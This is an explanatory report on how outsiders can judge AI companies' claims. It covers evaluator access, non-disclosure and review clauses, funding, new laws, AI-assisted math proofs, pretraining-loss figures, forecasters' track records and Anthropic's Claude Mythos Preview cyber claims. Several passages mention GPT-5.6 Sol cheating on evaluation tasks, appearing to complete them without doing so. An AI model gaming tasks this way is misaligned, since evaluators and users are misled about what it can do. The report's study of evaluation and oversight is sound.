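Companies have reason to hesitate to host embedded evaluators, who may overhear trade secrets and need support from busy engineers. Charnock and colleagues point out that banks and nuclear plants manage such problems with supervised devices, escorts and limits on where inspectors can work next. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has promised a continuing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay continuously, because companies change their models and safeguards so often that an evaluation that finds no problems may soon be out of date.

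### Finding something and finding nothing

Thin access weakens a negative result much more than a positive one. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If the model has it, an evaluator with thin access would find it 40% of the time, and one with deep access 95% of the time. Either evaluator would raise a false alarm 1% of the time if the model lacked the capability.

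| Evaluator's access | Outsider's confidence if the test finds the capability | Outsider's confidence if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | 94% | 21% |
| Deep | 98% | 2% |

If the test finds the capability, the outsider should be almost as confident that the model has it after the thin test as after the deep one. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the capability is about one in five after the thin test and about one in fifty after the deep one. A company that reports "outside experts found no dangerous capabilities" has therefore left out the most important fact, which is how likely those experts were to find any that existed.

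A positive result is this strong only if false alarms are rare. A model can appear to complete a task without doing it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated. If the evaluator with thin access did not check for cheating and raised false alarms 20% of the time, a positive result would leave the outsider only 46% confident. Before accepting that a model can do something, an outsider has good reason to find out whether anyone looked at how it succeeded.

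It also matters which version of the model succeeded. If an evaluator finds a capability in a helpful-only model, customers may be unable to use it, because the public version refuses or its filters block the answer. The company's own staff could still use it, as could a thief who steals the model or anyone who gets around the safeguards.

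## Judging an outside evaluation: who controlled what was published

The agreement that lets an evaluator test an unreleased model usually also limits what the evaluator can publish about it. A report can therefore be accurate and still omit something the evaluator wanted to include. Brundage and colleagues explain that companies usually grant private access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that these companies can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

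Five kinds of clause matter most, and each has a legitimate purpose:

| Clause | What the developer gains | What the evaluator or the public gains | How its effect might show in a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and payment | An evaluator it trusts with its secrets | Skilled work that donors might not fund | No word on who paid, or a company whose evaluators are always mild |
| Confidentiality | Rivals do not learn its methods or launch plans | The evaluator sees evidence the company would otherwise keep to itself | Conclusions without the evidence behind them |
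| Review before publication | A chance to catch leaked secrets and mistakes | Fewer errors | Plenty of detail on good results and little on bad ones |
| Withdrawal of access | A way to stop a test that goes wrong | More companies agree to try new kinds of test | No report at all, or no further reports after a critical one |
| Legal protection for testers | Testers who keep to the agreed scope, because they lose the protection outside it | Freedom to attack a system without fear of a lawsuit | If there is no protection, a report that avoids the most aggressive tests |

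### METR's notes on independence

METR tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR disclosed this in a "note on independence" attached to each report.

The communications department's involvement is worrying because part of its job is to protect the company's reputation. In the note on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would look for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. It reported that the review had not led it to change its conclusions or tone. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

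OpenAI approved METR's account of how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, so it evidently tolerates some embarrassment. A finding that a model was too dangerous to launch would harm the company far more, and nobody knows whether the informal understanding would hold in that case.

Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed in an online comment what METR had redacted from the GPT-5 report:

- further details and the exact wording of the checklist that OpenAI had answered
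- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August 2025, six days before the launch

Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. His statement deserves a good deal of weight, because he was in a position to know and a leaked draft could prove him wrong. But the redactions still made the conclusions harder for others to check. For example, an outsider who can't see the exact wording of the checklist can't tell whether OpenAI gave a broad or narrow assurance. Sato's statement also does not rule out that METR wrote the draft more cautiously because it knew OpenAI would read it.

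METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its six levels of confidentiality for companies' secrets. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies would presumably share less with an evaluator that leaked, but this secrecy also means that fewer of METR's own staff can check the work or notice if someone has softened it.

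### OpenAI's account of the same terms

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and that it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It gives METR's GPT-5 report as an example.

OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts. One requires an assessor to get written approval before publishing anything, and it does not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. This gives OpenAI more control than METR's informal understanding, which covered only confidential information, or OpenAI's own description, which covers confidential information and factual accuracy. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so METR's contract may differ. Checking facts is useful, but a company that dislikes a finding can nearly always dispute some fact in it.

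The contracts also define confidential information broadly, including the outputs of any model version that OpenAI has not released by the time the evaluator wants to publish. After a launch, an evaluator can repeat its tests on the public version and, under another excerpt, publish those results without approval. But OpenAI never releases the helpful-only version, so it may keep control of the results that best show whether a model has a dangerous ability. One excerpt ends most of the confidentiality after two years, by which time the model will probably be obsolete. Another makes the agreement's terms confidential, so an evaluator might need permission to tell readers about these restrictions.

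OpenAI handled disagreement more openly before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. It asked outside experts to criticise its method for estimating how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to do harm. OpenAI changed the method in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations. METR relies mainly on donations, and refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. OpenAI counts free use of its models as compensation, but METR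 evidently does not. If a company withdrew that free use, METR's other work would become more expensive.

Other organisations have different funding policies. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of testing their models, and discloses in its public reports whether it received funding. AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, has taken donations from employees at leading AI companies. The Decoder quotes its founder, Miles Brundage, as calling them "people who know where the bodies are buried" and who want more accountability. That may well be true, but they may also own shares in the companies AVERI wants audited. Many assessors are too small to turn down funding. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that they can easily become financially dependent on the companies they test.

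A promise not to tie payment to results helps less than it seems to, because the company can still hire someone else next time. If it knows which of ten evaluators is the most lenient, it can choose that one and get a favourable report without influencing anyone. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

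### Blocking a report and cutting it

METR negotiated better terms for its study of four companies' internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. Companies could also redact that information, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

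The right to withdraw and the right to redact mislead outsiders in different ways. Suppose that evaluators test 100 models and find a serious problem in 30 of them. If companies can block reports but not alter them, and they block 20 of the 30 unfavourable ones, the public sees 70 favourable reports and 10 unfavourable ones. Each favourable report is still right about its own model, but outsiders who generalised from the published reports would wrongly conclude that only one model in eight has a serious problem.

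Now suppose that companies cannot block a report but can delete findings from it, and that they delete the serious problem from 20 reports. The public sees 90 favourable reports, 20 of which (22%) conceal a serious problem, so the outsider has reason to doubt each favourable report.

A company's right to withdraw from a study can in practice give it influence over the wording, because an evaluator who wants to keep the company in may accept its edits. METR stood by its conclusions but admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its decisions, including which redactions it resisted. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment.

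### Does dependence soften findings?

An evaluator who needs access to next year's model may judge this year's leniently, even if nobody makes a threat. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites the researcher Meredith Whittaker, who argues that scholars who rely on the industry's computers and data feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings even when no one censors them. A reader commenting under METR's Frontier Risk Report thought that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

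The reply is that an evaluator needs its reputation more than it needs any single company's goodwill. An evaluator known for flattery would be of little use to the public or to donors, and eventually to the company, since nobody would believe its praise. If the evaluator also discloses the terms it worked under, readers can take them into account. This argument is stronger for METR, which has many donors and several companies to study, than for a small firm with one large client. It also holds only if someone can eventually find out that the evaluator was too lenient.

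METR's record gives the reply some support. Its critical review of Anthropic's report in May 2026 drew on private material from Anthropic, and METR released both an original and an updated version, with an appendix on the differences. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access from August, so METR did not lose access because of its criticism, at least with that company on that occasion. But outsiders cannot see the criticisms that METR decided not to publish, and METR has admitted that there were some.

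Several kinds of evidence would help to show whether access softens an evaluator's findings:

- Drafts. If an independent body kept a copy of each draft from before the company's review, it could report whether the conclusions had changed. This would catch pressure during the review but not caution beforehand.
- Reports on companies that gave no help. A page on METR's website lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 done in partnership with developers and three without them. An evaluator who softens its findings for partners should be harsher about other companies' models when the test results are similar. The comparison is difficult here, because the three reports all cover Chinese models with published weights, which differ from the others in many ways.
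- Later revelations. Leaks, lawsuits and accidents sometimes expose a problem after a favourable evaluation. What matters is whether the evaluator knew about it. METR's confidence in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face attack looks like an honest misjudgement, because the same report admitted how hard such monitoring was to check from outside.
- What happens to critics. If companies invite harsh evaluators back as often as gentle ones, evaluators have less reason to hold back. To measure this, outsiders would need to know when a company had refused or ended access, and at present companies need not tell them.

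Until such evidence exists, an outsider can give a dependent evaluator's criticism more weight than its praise, because the evaluator may be inclined to favor the developer.

### Terms that would make evaluators more independent

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published a minimum standard called AEF-1 in 2025. According to Adan and colleagues, it requires that the evaluator have enough access, computing power and time for the job, and leaves the evaluator free to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. At the least, the evaluator must be able to put its own questions to the model.

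SecureBio helped write the AEF-1 standard and explains how it applies it. It controls the analysis and writing of its public reports, discloses which versions of a model it could test, and lets developers point out confidential business information before publication. Developers may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions. It also goes beyond the standard by keeping some test questions private, to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the others.

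These are good rules, but an evaluator can follow them only if its contract allows it to. SecureBio has tested OpenAI's models before release, and the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 do not stop OpenAI from refusing to approve publication because a result is unfavourable. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms, but an outsider would have to see its contract to know.

Evaluators may have good reasons of their own to withhold details. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends withholding details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the test, but it does not list embarrassment to the developer as a reason.

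Charnock and colleagues propose fuller terms for embedded assessments. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing a request. The company would promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Evaluators would keep any legal right to blow the whistle. They would have to disclose their conflicts of interest and could not accept payment that depended on the outcome. They would publish a detailed report at least every three months, and the company would publish its response. If the company ignored a serious problem, the evaluators could take it to the board and, in the worst cases, to a government body.

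The hardest question is what the company may redact. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the work and its terms. Amodei has proposed giving Anthropic less power to redact. It could remove material that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. However, almost any unfavourable finding about a product is commercially sensitive, so a lot would depend on who decided what to redact. Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluator, who would also tell readers whether a redaction affected the conclusions.

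Charnock and colleagues also discuss a compromise for companies nervous about hosting evaluators. The company could block publication of the findings, but the public would still learn that the assessment had taken place, when, and for what purpose. That would be a clear improvement on silent withdrawal, because outsiders would know that findings had been withheld.

Adan and colleagues ask a more basic question, which is whether an evaluator could do the work at all if its suppliers stopped helping. Their framework has four parts:

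- Power: who decides what to test, and who controls the computers, data, money and models that the test needs?
- Access: on what terms can the evaluator use these resources, and can the supplier withdraw them?
- Adequacy: are they good enough for the purpose?
- Independence: can the evaluator choose its targets, publish freely, test aggressively and continue with later models without anyone's permission?

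Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In one exercise, Kenya's institute designed new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published records do not show it running any models. Across the cases, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the resources were at most partly independent. The sample is small, and the researchers worked from published documents, which may not record everything an institute did.

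By the same standard, METR would be only partly independent when it tests an unreleased model. METR designs the tests and nobody pays it for the results, but the developer supplies the model and can decline to supply the next one. METR avoids this dependence only when it tests open-weight models.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, laws and official codes have begun to limit companies' freedom to refuse outside scrutiny:

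| Rule | What it requires | Who controls outside evaluators' access |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators test their models in certain circumstances, with "appropriate" access | The company chooses the evaluator, but cannot always do without one |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | The company |
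| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | The company |
| Illinois's SB 315, in force from the start of 2027 | Published safety frameworks and, from 2028, an independent audit every year | The company chooses the auditor, but must have one |

The EU code probably changes access to the models themselves the most. It does not define "appropriate", so a company makes the first judgement about how much access to give. A company can also decline to sign, but it must then show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

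The laws in California and New York give outsiders more to read, but they do not require a company to admit an auditor. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Charnock and colleagues quote its text, which requires the company to "retain a third party" to audit its compliance, so the company still selects the auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The auditor will check whether the company has met the law's requirements, such as publishing a framework that explains how it uses outside assessors. An auditor could do this without running the company's models or assessing what they can do.

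## Checking claims against public results and past statements

Without an access agreement, outsiders can still check a result that a company publishes in full, or look up what its executives predicted five years ago. In 2026 the best examples of checkable results came from mathematics.

### Proofs that outsiders can check

Some results take minutes to check. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if a polynomial map passes a certain test on its derivatives, another polynomial map can always undo it. By July 2026 someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a map in three dimensions that passes the test but cannot be undone. Checking this means calculating one determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the example is extremely quick to verify and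 highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

Other results have to be checked by experts. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among a large number of points in a plane, the pairs exactly one unit apart can only slightly outnumber the points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. The argument covers arbitrarily large sets of points, so nobody can check it by counting pairs. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified it.

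On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) reported that the proof filled more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had not yet written a paper. Checking the proof needed software, and he had published it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) warned that no outside expert had reviewed the proof. That warning was right on the first day, but MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reported that two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library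 endorsed the proof the next day.

Reviewers had four things to establish:

1. The proof is of the right statement. Software compared its conclusion with the version of the hypothesis in Lean's public library, because a valid proof of a slightly different statement would be worthless.
2. The published code really produces the proof. An independent rebuild matched it byte for byte.
3. Every step follows. Several checking programs accepted the proof, so a bug in one of them is unlikely to have hidden a mistake.
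4. The proof assumes nothing improper. It uses only Lean's standard axioms, so Alpöge had not slipped in the hard part as an assumption.

Few people can do this checking themselves, but the rest can rely on people outside Anthropic, whose work others can repeat. Checking also exposes failures quickly. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a mathematician at Stanford posted someone else's draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, written without AI. Within hours, readers using several AI models had reported problems with it.

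### What a checked proof leaves out

A checked proof shows that a system and the people helping it succeeded once. Unless the company discloses more, outsiders do not learn how many attempts failed, what the success cost or how much the people helped.

Anthropic disclosed an unusual amount about an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased model to "take a real stab" at the problem. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and the model spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. The hypothesis says that certain points all lie on one line. The model proved that at least 67.2% of them do, up from the previous record of 41.6%, but it did not prove the full hypothesis.

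Two of the 60 copies developed the main ideas, and 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. Sumner helped mostly by sending messages such as "keep going". These messages mattered because an outsider who had stopped after the first 650 ideas would have concluded that the model could not do it.

The model wrote 31 million tokens (words or parts of words) in all. At an assumed $50 per million, that would cost about $1,550, not counting the text the model read or the time of the mathematicians who checked its work. Outsiders can use the disclosure to roughly estimate what this success cost, but not how often a similar effort on another problem would fail.

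Alpöge gave the model much more mathematical help with the full proof. He says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. The proof does not show who contributed what, so outsiders have to rely on his account. They can be fairly sure that Claude mattered, because mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years without it. But they cannot tell how far Claude would have got with Sumner instead of Alpöge.

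Checking a proof also doesn't show where its ideas came from. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a dispute over credit followed. In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI's researchers said that neither they nor their AI agents had seen other mathematicians' work on the problem before its release, but they could not rule out that de-identified data from those mathematicians' use of OpenAI's products may have helped to improve its models. The proof had passed Lean's checks, but outsiders would need OpenAI's training records to settle that question.

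People can also read too much into a correct result. After the August announcement, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Anthropic had also said that it did not expect the new techniques to lead to a proof. Both were sensible descriptions of the August result, but anyone who took them to mean that AI was nowhere near a proof was shown to be wrong within about three months.

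### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the company, made a similar announcement. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of the hundreds of problems Erdős left.

Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom's site listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted his post within days. Bubeck acknowledged that GPT-5 had only found existing solutions, but pointed out that searching the mathematical literature is hard.

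Bloom could make this correction without access to GPT-5 because he knew what "open" meant on his own website and could see that the solutions came from existing papers. OpenAI's staff reliably reported what GPT-5 had produced but misinterpreted its significance.

A reader who knew no mathematics could have noticed that Weil announced ten solutions without publishing ten new proofs. That would have been a good reason to wait before accepting his claim, but not to conclude that AI could never solve such problems. Seven months later, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart, which was much better known than most of the Erdős problems on Bloom's list.

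### OpenAI's pretraining record

Companies sometimes publish data that outsiders can analyse for themselves. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released a record of how well the company's models had predicted text since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that AI companies should use this measure to set shared safety standards. He admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

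The figures describe *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The tester shows the model some text, notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

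log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A lower figure is better. Reversing the logarithm turns it back into a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean). Here are the main figures that overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists, with the probabilities they imply:

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
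|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Two days later, METR published its own analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It plotted OpenAI's figures by date and fitted two straight lines, which anyone with the published figures could repeat. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

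The sevenfold figure is less certain than the acceleration itself. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimate ranges from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how the trend is fitted. The ratio is also large partly because the earlier slope was nearly flat. If log-perplexity had been falling by 0.044 per year before February, the same recent progress would have been only a 3.5-fold acceleration.

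Outsiders also disagree about the cause. METR's analysis appeared while many people were asking whether AI had begun to speed up AI research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposed the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of saved-up research all at once. If that is right, progress should slow again once OpenAI has caught up.

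Anthropic's record gives this explanation some support. Kaplan (2026) published the company's own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thought Anthropic's progress had also accelerated in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had not stalled beforehand.

The acceleration also doesn't show that OpenAI's finished products are improving seven times as fast. Two broad capability indexes, from Epoch AI and METR, have no matching break in trend. Pretraining is only part of what makes a model useful. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining results but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks.

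Outsiders still have to trust OpenAI on several points:

- The measurements. OpenAI tested its models on code from its own private codebase, so nobody outside can repeat the tests or confirm that the models had never trained on that code.
- The size of the test. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits it had little text to test on. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though the blog's author doubts it.
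- The adjustments. OpenAI's models have not all divided text into tokens in the same way, and it is unclear whether the company corrected for this.
- The cause of the improvement. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against computing power. Without that, outsiders cannot tell how much of the progress came from better methods and how much from bigger computers.

The way a model divides text matters even more in comparisons between companies. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, so the second looks much better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, but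 someone has to notice that the adjustment is needed.

### Checking the checkers

Outsiders can do more when they get the underlying data as well as summary figures. For example, when METR calculates time horizons, it estimates how long each task takes a human and treats that estimate as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for the uncertainty in these human times. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make any particular horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An outsider should therefore trust METR's trend more than its figure for one model. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data.

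Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a human 30 minutes are not much harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

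Public scores can also cast doubt on conclusions drawn from private data. METR's study of Anthropic attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noticed in Epoch AI's public index that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. People usually attribute that earlier speedup to the arrival of reasoning models, and Anthropic might simply have got the same benefit a year later.

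*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways and finds that a sudden jump followed by a milder acceleration, of about 1.6 times, also fits well. This is a good objection, but public scores cannot show how Anthropic's engineers spend their time, and METR had evidence on this that it could not publish. Outsiders can therefore show that another explanation also fits the published scores, but they cannot tell which is right.

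### Scoring a track record

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a novice has about an expert. To use one fairly, an outsider has to collect claims and their dates, decide what would count as success, and only then look up what happened.

If the speaker gave probabilities, the outsider can calculate a *Brier score*. This is the average of (p − o)² across the claims, where p is the probability the speaker gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident of each of ten claims and eight come true. Her score is (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.17. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so her predictions are useful. She would have scored slightly better, 0.16, if she had said 80% each time, because that matches how often she was right.

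Most public claims come without a probability, so an outsider can usually record only whether the speaker was wrong and in which direction:

| Date | Speaker | Claim | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla (insider) | Over a million robotaxis by the end of 2020 | A small service for invited guests opened in June 2025 | Expected progress too soon |
| March 2022 | Gary Marcus (sceptic) | Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, is "hitting a wall" | GPT-4 came out a year later, and progress continued | Expected too little progress |
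| November 2024 | Sam Altman, OpenAI (insider) | "There is no wall" | OpenAI demonstrated o3 the next month | None, though the claim was vague |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic (insider) | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Not true of programmers in general six months later | Expected progress too soon |
| March 2025 | METR (evaluator) | The length of task AI can do doubles about every seven months | Leading models arrived ahead of the trend | Expected progress slightly too late |
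| Before November 2026 | AI Futures Project (forecasters) | At most even odds that AI can replace the best AI researchers before 2029 | Unresolved, but they now expect it in 2027 | Too late, by their own later judgement |

Musk promised a robotaxi service within about 20 months, but it took 74 months to open, or 3.7 times as long. He forecast badly despite having access to everything Tesla knew. The delay did not make him cautious. In July 2025 he predicted that Tesla's robotaxis would probably reach half of the American population by the end of the year, but they were in two metropolitan areas when the year ended. Musk was right that Tesla would eventually offer robotaxis, so outsiders can treat his promises as better evidence of what the company is working on than of when it will succeed.

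OpenAI already had its first reasoning models when Altman made his claim, and public results later supported him. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the time such models appeared. It found no acceleration on the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* notes that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each reached METR's predicted task length one to three months early.

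Many sceptics said in 2024 that pretraining had stopped delivering large gains, and OpenAI's own record now shows little improvement from pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. They were right about pretraining at OpenAI, but any who concluded that AI would stop improving were wrong. Marcus also complained in his essay that AI systems were unreliable, which remained true long after GPT-4. Scoring speakers fairly therefore requires judging each claim separately, even when they combined several.

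Forecasters who revise their forecasts are harder to score. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts, and Nextgov/FCW reported that another group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI was speeding up research much more than he had expected. These revisions count against the earlier forecasts, but they do not show that the new ones are right. They are also not fully independent, since Davidson was responding to METR's study of Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at one company. If nostalgebraist's objection is correct, both may have revised their views too much.

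### Memorable cases

A success rate for insiders or sceptics based on these six claims would be unreliable, because all six are well known, and people remember predictions that were spectacularly wrong or right. Suppose an insider makes 50 dated claims and 40 come true. If the public remembers two of the 40 successes and six of the 10 failures, the insider will seem to be right 25% of the time instead of 80%. Fans who remember only the successes will overestimate the insider's accuracy.

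To avoid this, an outsider can choose where to look before knowing what they will find. For example, they could score every dated prediction in a company's earnings calls for one year, including the dull ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic about many AI claims, published a list of dated predictions in January 2018 and has graded them in public every January since, so readers can count his misses without relying on memory.

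## A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that almost nobody outside the company could test. Anthropic said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to go on general sale. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners that would get the model instead, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations would also get it, to repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

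### Four claims in one announcement

Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake in a program that an attacker might be able to use. Exploiting it means working out how to use it, for example to take control of a machine. Many flaws are of no use to attackers, and a network with alert defenders may survive an attack that uses a good one. An outsider therefore had at least four claims to judge:

| Claim | What Anthropic wrote in April | What outsiders could check that month |
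|---|---|---|
| The model finds serious flaws | It had found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser | A few flaws that had already been fixed |
| It exploits them | It had built working attacks on the Firefox browser 181 times, against two for the previous model | A few examples, and a British government test |
| It can attack defended networks | Nothing explicit, though some readers inferred it | The same test, on networks without defenders |
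| It endangers the public | If such abilities spread, the effects on economies, public safety and national security could be severe | Very little, because this is a forecast |

Anthropic's staff could report firsthand on the first two claims because they had run the model and could count what it found. Assessing the other two requires an analyst who knows how real networks are defended and what criminals would do with the model.

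In each of the first two claims, Anthropic said both that the model was good at these tasks and that it was a leap beyond earlier models. Someone could accept the first part and reject the second.

### What Anthropic chose to show

Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's warning was an admission or an advertisement, but they could more easily allow for the company's selection of examples. Writing for Anthropic in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would help attackers. This was a good reason for secrecy, but it left outsiders with only a handful of examples, all picked by the company.

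The best-known example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic disclosed that it had run the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total, and had found several dozen other problems. The run that found the famous flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Finding the flaw was good evidence of the model's ability even after a thousand attempts, because human experts had missed it for 27 years.

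One old flaw could not show that there were thousands of serious ones, so Anthropic relied on contractors who had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic paid the contractors and sent them the findings it considered most severe, so the 198 were not a random sample.

A critic of the Firefox figures pointed out that Anthropic had tested the model on a copy of the browser without some of its usual defences, and that nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the model's rate of full success fell from 72% to 4.4%. That is still higher than the previous model's rate with the flaws included, which was about 1%.

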